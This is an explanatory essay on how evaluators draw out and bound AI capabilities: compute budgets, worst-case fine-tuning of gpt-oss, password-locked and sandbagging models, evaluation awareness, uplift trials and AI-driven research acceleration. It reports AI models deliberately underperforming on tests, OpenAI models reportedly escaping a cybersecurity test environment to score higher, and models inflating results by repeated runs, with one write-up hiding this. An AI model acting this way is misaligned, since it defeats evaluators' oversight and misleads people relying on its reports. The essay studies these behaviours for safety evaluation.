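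Scaffolds often help partly by making the model do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several setups on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The setups ranked in the same order by average score and by average cost. One of them had the agent stop and report any difficulty, which may have helped just because the agent reasoned more while writing the report. But an agent that gets further also plays more levels, which costs more, so the ranking doesn't prove that spending more caused the higher scores.

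In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published a more direct test of the effect of computing time, in which models were given larger budgets on private cybersecurity tasks. Success rates rose substantially for old and new models, and the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. Tests with a fixed budget can therefore miss more of what models can do with each generation.

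AISI then ran models with large computing budgets on benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare as well as cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the extra computing power helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code. It made little difference when feedback was missing or late. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

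The same study found a power law linking the time a human expert needs for a task to the number of tokens an agent uses, based on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. The relationship has the form *N* = *cT*^*k*, where *N* is the number of tokens, *T* is the expert's time, and *c* and *k* are constants fitted to the data. Testers can use such a curve to choose a token budget in advance. If tasks of a certain length usually take 10 million tokens, a failure after 2.5 million is very weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

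AISI now states the token budget along with the result. In May 2026, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test. It added that testing with this token limit understates what the best models can do. Larger budgets cost more, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

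More computing time doesn't always help, and testers can look for signs that it wouldn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, neither agent used all its available computing power, and expert reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement, such as their choice of experiments. This suggests that more computing power would not have fixed the main problem. The scaffold is a likelier source of error, because a fault in it sometimes reset the agents and erased what they had learned. The researchers also tried a second scaffold, but refined it less than the first.

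### OpenAI's search for a worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the upper bound on gpt-oss's capabilities before OpenAI released its weights in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant training data and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

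They made one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept a harder professional set for the final test. They compared both with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from three other developers.

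The training substantially improved many biology scores, partly by removing refusals. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On external tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, any improvement on the professional exercises was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Without hints, no model succeeded on simulated networks that required a long series of steps. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

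Wallace and colleagues also looked for signs that more effort would raise the model's scores. They trained the cybersecurity version on a stronger model's successful attempts, and had it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points. In biology, having several copies vote on an answer did not help. Repeated attempts were more promising, and by extrapolating a curve, they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

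These small gains are good evidence that the researchers had nearly exhausted their own methods, but weaker evidence about what others could do. The researchers acknowledged that their training sets were small and their scaffolds basic. The cybersecurity version often failed because it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools or stopped too early, and a better scaffold might fix these problems. Someone could also train the model on the kinds of documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

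The comparison with o3 leaves little room for error in biology, because the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. The upper bound on gpt-oss therefore depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. It must also hold against methods that people invent later.

### From a measured gap to a safety margin

Once a developer knows how much ability testers tend to miss, it can add that amount to a model's score before comparing it with a threshold. AISI's elicitation team cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have, though AISI does not give one figure for all tasks. To convert this gain to points on a test, the developer needs to know how scores rise with compute.

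Suppose a model scores 38% with simple prompts, the threshold is 50%, and each tenfold increase in training compute has added 8 points. If better elicitation could improve the score as much as a twentyfold increase in compute, it could add 8 × log₁₀ 20, or about 10.4 points. The adjusted score would be 48.4%, just under the threshold. If each tenfold increase had added 12 points, the adjusted score would be 53.6%, and the developer could not claim that the model's capability is below the threshold.

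A margin of this size suits a lightly tested model. If a team has already fine-tuned the model and built a good scaffold, its score includes much of the gain, and the margin only has to cover what others might still find. The developer can estimate this remaining gain from past models by comparing its team's score before release with the best score anyone has got since. If the largest improvement among 19 past models was seven points, the next model has a 95% chance of improving by no more than that, provided it resembles the others. This condition may not hold, because AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets.

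The margin may also be too small if the model deliberately underperformed on the test. If it scored 38% when it could have scored 80%, for example, adding ten points would not be nearly enough.

### The argument that training removes underperformance

Clymer, in the essay for Redwood Research, sets out what has to be true for fine-tuning to reveal an ability that a model is hiding:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
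2. The training penalises it for doing so.
3. The model then stops underperforming, on the test tasks as well as in training.

Training may not catch a model that holds back if there are too few training tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks equally between a training set and a test set. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other AI systems, and the collusion task is in the test set, training never penalises the model for holding back. Developers might also make the two sets different on purpose, so that training reveals abilities without teaching new ones, but this gives the model more opportunity to hold back only in the test.

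A model may also be able to tell its own writing from a human demonstration. It could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully during training but underperform again when it writes its own answers. Clymer suggests mixing human and model-written text unpredictably within each demonstration, so that the model can't tell which parts to take seriously.

Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or grades reflect what the model can do, and people might not be able to produce or recognise its best work. Even a model weaker than people overall may do best with methods a person wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to copy the experts could make it worse.

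Clymer thinks training would probably remove underperformance that it penalises, because "do your best" is a simple rule to learn. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples for the same reason. But if the model underperforms on only one task in thousands, the behaviour hardly affects its average loss, and training may leave it in place. Models that learn over weeks of use might have abilities that no short training run can bring out. If a model avoids its best strategies during reinforcement learning, a person could suggest one and check that the model follows it.

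A developer can also argue that targeted underperformance is unlikely. A model that holds back on only a few tasks risks leaving a noticeable gap in its abilities. If it holds back on many, training is more likely to remove the behaviour by accident. The argument is weaker when nobody knows how well the model should perform.

### Models with passwords

Researchers can test the argument by building models with known hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the models on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

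For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level, but often left it well below what the locked model could do. Testers who can produce only mediocre demonstrations may therefore get a misleadingly low result, and more demonstrations of the same quality won't fix it.

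Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. In mathematics, the weaker model was so bad that the locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution that could be rewarded. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning could not recover any of the ability.

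The next year, Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods for drawing out hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues also made a locked model that was harder to unlock by adding "circuit breaking", training that disrupts the model's internal state whenever the password is missing.

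### A game between two teams

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, made the problem more realistic by having one team hide abilities and another look for them. The first team produced five models, two of which imitated a smaller model unless they received a password. One did this on many tasks and the other only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three models did not hide abilities, but the team gave two of them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

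The second team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it declared fit for use was the one underperforming on many tasks. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

Training worked much better for recovering ability than for identifying which models were underperforming. After training on one correct demonstration of a task, the broad underperformer did better than it had with its password. Tests after the game showed that the same method would have raised the other underperformer's score on capture-the-flag exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it. Training also raised the scores of some models that had not been underperforming by about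 ten points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

Testers who only need an upper bound can accept such false alarms, because the higher score makes the bound more cautious. Training on the wrong task is a bigger problem. The model that held back on capture-the-flag exercises did not improve on them after training on other tasks, and teaching the models to stop refusing requests revealed no hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often the methods would work.

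### Unlocking a model from the inside

Two papers from August 2026 recovered hidden abilities without any training. At each layer, a model represents its current state as a long list of numbers. Le and colleagues compared this state when a model answered honestly and when it held back. The difference between the averages gave a direction, *v*. They then moved the state, *h*, to the position *t* that it normally has along this direction during honest answers:

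*h*_new = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on average, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous subjects, but not on a model that researchers had made to underperform in a different way. Testers therefore need examples of honest behaviour from a model with the same kind of lock, which could be hard to get if they don't know why the model is underperforming.

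*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) proposes an explanation of when such a change works. It suggests that early layers record that the model should do badly, and a later layer uses this record to choose an answer. Changing the record between those layers should restore the honest answer. A change at one layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed in all 15 runs on circuit-broken models. A second method recovered the full ability of the circuit-broken models by inserting saved internal data from a password. A wrong password worked as well as the right one, but omitting the symbols around the password reduced recovery to 60–70%.

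*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared more methods. It found groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, that worked together less closely when a model held back. The paper's own method adjusted the heads whose connections had weakened most. The table shows the accuracy of several methods on locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. Results involving training or noise are averages of five runs.

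| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
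| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method was best on every model. A tester who relied on full fine-tuning would have reported 17.8% for the password-locked chat model, even though five examples in the prompt raised its score to 51.4%. The demonstrations for fine-tuning came from a general-knowledge test, which may not have resembled the locked task closely enough. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. An upper bound should therefore use the best result from several methods and repeated runs.

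Testers also have to check that a recovered ability is usable. Le and colleagues changed the internal state of a released circuit-broken model and seemed to recover 89% of its lost accuracy, but they had scored only the letter of its multiple-choice answers. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the real recovery at 35%.

### Why a built test case may be easier

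These experiments all use models that researchers made to underperform. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that training can remove, but a model that underperforms to further its own goals might follow a more complicated one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they first trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. Their locked models also imitated weak but genuine attempts, which reinforcement learning could improve on.

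They tested one of these concerns by training small models to hide an ability from the start instead of adding the lock later. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, still a small number. This suggests that locks added later are somewhat easier to remove, though the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was a simple number puzzle.

A model that sandbags without being trained to might also be easier to catch. The models in the game between two teams had learned in training when to fail, so they didn't need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model without this training might have to work out when and how to underperform, and that testers might see this reasoning in its chain of thought. But such a model could also adapt when testers tried to stop it.

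Even with better imitations of sandbagging models, nobody may know the true score of a model that sandbags naturally. With a locked model, researchers can use the password to find out how much ability they should recover. Clymer also points out that a model could underperform in the experiment meant to show whether it can resist elicitation.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that hides an ability only from testers must be able to recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that advanced models can sometimes recognise tests, behave differently when they do, and lower their performance to match a weaker system. Le and colleagues trained a small model to fail whenever its prompt indicated an evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 4% when the cue was worded in a way that had not appeared in training. This shows that a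 model can learn the behaviour, but it doesn't show that current models have learned it without being trained to.

A score of 4% is suspicious in itself. Random guessing on four-option questions should score about 25%, and the chance of getting four or fewer right out of 100 is less than one in 50 million. To score that low, a model has to identify many of the right answers and avoid them. A more careful sandbagger would score near 25% or copy a weaker model's mistakes.

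Recognising a test doesn't always lower a model's score. Tan and colleagues mention that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and got into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. One analysis concluded that the models had broken the rules to get a higher score. Current training often rewards success on tests, which may make underperformance less likely, but a model could still underperform if it expects a high score to have bad consequences.

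*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test this directly. Researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions, either alone or with a warning that the question belongs to a dangerous-capability test and that a high score will lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities. If the model does worse with the warning, it is probably holding back. If its scores are the same, it may not be holding back, or it may have recognised both conditions as tests and held back in both.

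An upper bound can be far too low if the model recognises tests and deliberately fails them. Suppose a model fails all 300 trials of a dangerous task, which would normally give a 95% upper bound of 1% on its success rate. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and failed them on purpose, only the other 30 measure its ability, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If it did this on every trial, the trials give no upper bound. Testers would need to estimate how often the model recognises their tests, and that estimate could also be too low if the model hides its awareness.

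### Measuring performance against effort

A better study would measure how quickly the gains from further elicitation shrink. Six independent teams could each receive a copy of the same model and a fixed amount of labour and computing power. They would choose their own prompts, scaffolds and training methods, then submit their best version at several points. The organisers would test every submission on new tasks and keep the results private until the end so that the teams couldn't copy one another.

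Suppose the teams' average scores are 20% after one person-week each, 28% after four, 33% after 16 and 36% after 64. Successive fourfold increases in effort add 8, 5 and 3 points. If each gain continues to be about 0.6 times the one before, the score will level off near 40.5%. If every further fourfold increase instead adds 3 points, the score will reach 45% after 4,096 person-weeks. Both forecasts fit the data so far, so a cautious bound would use 45% and add a margin for the difference between an average team and the best one. A seventh team with a much larger budget could test the forecasts.

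The organisers should also include models with hidden abilities, without telling the teams which models these are. The organisers should lock the abilities in several ways, including some that no published method can undo. If the teams recover nearly all the ability from most of the locked models but almost none from the rest, the organisers will know which kinds of underperformance their bound covers.

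## Does a test score limit what happens in the world?

Even when testers draw out everything a model can do, their score measures only its performance on a test. A crossword entrant might do much worse than the organisers' tests suggest if they have to guess which of the phone model's answers to trust, or much better if they are stuck on only a few clues. A score can put an upper bound on harm only if someone has worked out how scores relate to what people achieve with the model.

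### High scores and reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not explained how their test scores relate to what happens in the world. OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how the scores led to that conclusion, or what scores would have changed it. OpenAI later relied on the same judgement for its upper bound on gpt-oss in biology.

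For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and it mostly did not explain its thresholds. It had earlier said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored so high on one set of biology questions that the set could no longer rule out danger. It did not repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models.

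Once a model passes a test that is easier than the real task, the test no longer gives an upper bound on what the model can do, though the model may still be harmless. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than guiding a beginner through weeks of it. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay defended Anthropic's high thresholds on similar grounds, since the tests didn't require a long memory or learning on the job. That is a reasonable argument for treating a high score as poor evidence of danger, but a high score still isn't evidence of safety, so the companies needed some other evidence that their models gave little practical help.

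Anthropic's report partly answers this criticism for cybersecurity by explaining what failing one set of hacking exercises would mean. Anthropic argued that models that fail them are unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much, because real systems are more complex and change quickly. But for the network simulations it treated as key indicators, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

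Testers also have to count successes in a way that matches how people use a model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, with one attempt per task, and then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. The higher score is the better guide only if users can easily tell which attempt worked.

METR made a similar complaint in May 2026, after reviewing what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk.

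### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift study measures practical help directly. Researchers randomly divide people into a group with AI and a group without, give both the same tasks, and compare the results. If *p*₁ is the success rate with AI and *p*₀ the rate without it, the uplift is often written as a ratio:

RR = *p*₁ / *p*₀

The upper bound on uplift is the upper end of the trial's confidence interval for this ratio. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a model is harmless, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect.

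The largest public trial in a biology laboratory shows how wide the interval can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. They had goals and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

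The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or cutting it to less than 2%.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Across the four later tasks, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

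The bound is loose because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people in each group finished, researchers would need about 460 people per group by a standard approximation, six times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

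The bound also applies only to people who use AI as these novices did. They had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped. But better prompting or software built for laboratory work might have made a difference. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The tasks also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so the participants had an easier job than someone starting from nothing.

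Even with these limits, the trial is better evidence than the biology scores of how much models help novices. Models that beat experts on written tests helped novices too little for a trial of 153 people to measure the benefit reliably. This supports the companies' conclusion that mid-2025 models gave novices limited help, but the companies reached that conclusion before this evidence was available.

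### Developers who won't work without AI

In 2025, METR got a much more precise result from only 16 people by randomising tasks instead of participants. The participants were experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they contributed to. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. METR could then compare each programmer's work with and without AI, which removed much of the variation that makes trials with separate groups imprecise.

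With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Even the favourable end of the interval was a small slowdown, so METR's upper bound on the average speedup was below zero for these programmers and the tools of early 2025. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. The same tools did well on programming benchmarks, so neither test scores nor users' impressions were a reliable guide to this effect.

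When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the method worked less well. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less. Programmers could also run several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. For programmers from the first trial, METR now estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and it thought the true saving was probably larger.

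This bias is a serious problem for an upper bound, because it makes AI look less helpful than it is. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by recruiting people who were willing to work without AI. The same problem may affect future laboratory trials as novices come to rely on chatbots. In the 2025 trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

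Surveys avoid the problem, but they rely on the same kind of impressions that misled the programmers in 2025. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median estimates were that AI tools had made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the effects were this large. A developer could use such figures to follow a trend, but they would make a weak upper bound.

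Trials are also slow and expensive. The novices spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants could use it for only about the last two weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would fall months behind its competitors. In practice, a trial can set a bound for one generation of models, and developers have to use cheaper tests to judge whether the next generation differs enough to need another trial.

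### Inventing a training method

Unlike laboratory biology, AI research happens on computers, so testers can give a model the real task instead of questions about it. Models often do much worse on these tasks than their programming and mathematics scores would suggest.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around a recent paper in which human researchers introduced a way of training a model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each. The models had to invent, program and test a training method of their own without internet access. Epoch compared their improvement over a strong existing method with the human researchers' improvement.

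On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain. But its method made training much slower. With equal running time, Sol achieved only 15%, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their own records show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Someone who relied on these reports would have greatly overestimated what the models had discovered.

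Newer models had probably seen the human paper in their training data, so the task tested whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

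In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results, mainly because of the agents' poor judgement.

These tests are detailed but cover only three problems. Epoch used one training method, and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions. If these were a random sample of AI research problems and models failed all three, the 95% upper bound on the models' success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The studies show what goes wrong when a model works alone, but they are far too small to show that it rarely succeeds.

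### Tasks that need judgement

METR has tried to test judgement more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's main set of tests in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of the new tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

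The models are improving at this work, however. METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar must be lower than the standard for a design METR would actually use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can check a mathematical answer thousands of times, but judging an evaluation design takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree.

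Developers can also count how often agents finish work that their staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks this inside the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

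OpenAI says its models do worse on these assignments than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can do 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. The figures measure different mixtures of work, so a developer couldn't use the ratio to correct a score. But the evidence from Epoch, METR and OpenAI indicates that scores on tidy tasks overstate how well models do AI research by themselves.

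### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI has more than a small effect on the speed of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

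METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

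METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and progress is now 1.9 times as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power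 between safety and other work before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The public evidence has a further weakness. METR measured the effect of AI on research mainly by how fast benchmark scores rose, so both sides of the comparison rely on test scores. If benchmark scores overstate practical ability, the gain in practical ability may be smaller than the scores suggest. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

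The assessment still does not support an upper bound below a doubling well. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. To show that Anthropic was below the threshold, the interval would have to end below 2, but it extends to 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though the catastrophic risk from them was low.

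### How weak researchers can speed up research

Models that can't design one useful evaluation could still help to double the pace of progress. The simplest explanation is that people supply the judgement and models do much of the rest. For example, a model that would choose the wrong experiment can be very useful to a researcher who has chosen a good one. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, which agrees with Epoch's result.

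Cotra argues that the speedup of individual researchers must be much larger than two. The company's models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If growth in computing power hasn't accelerated, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress in algorithms depends equally on labour *L* and experimental computing power *K*:

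progress ∝ *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5

With *K* unchanged, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the speedup is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, but METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed how wrong such reports can be.

The answer depends heavily on labour's exponent. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, labour would need to rise only 2.7 to 4.8 times. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

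The tests of judgement give some reason to doubt the tenfold figure. If researchers still have to do a fifth of their former work unaided and at the old speed, they can't become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else. For a tenfold speedup, that share can be at most a tenth. Either judgement takes up little of a researcher's time, or AI speeds up judgement without being able to replace it, or the true speedup is less than tenfold. Time records from the companies could show which is right.

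An upper bound on what a model can do alone therefore doesn't limit what people can do with it. Epoch's result is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about a model secretly running its own research programme. It is nearly irrelevant if the worry is that AI progress will become too fast for safety work to keep up, because in that case hundreds of skilled researchers will be correcting the model's mistakes.

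### A standing trial with several models

Researchers could best link scores to effects with a trial that includes several models of different ability. Most uplift studies compare one set of models with no AI, so they give only one point on the curve that relates scores to effects. Suppose one group of novices has only the internet, and three other groups each have a model that scores 130, 145 or 160 on a capability index and is kept unchanged during the trial. If 40% of novices succeed without AI and 42%, 48% and 57% succeed with the three models, the organisers can fit a curve and predict that a model scoring 165 would raise the success rate to about 59%. The upper end of the prediction interval would be a provisional upper bound on that rate, which a developer could have on the day it finished testing the model.

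The organisers would then add a group with the new model and check the prediction. British doctors ran a similar trial, RECOVERY, during the Covid-19 pandemic, adding and dropping treatments as evidence came in. If the predictions were accurate for several new models, people would have a reason to trust the next prediction. They would learn from failed predictions that the score was a poor guide, which they could not learn from another high score.

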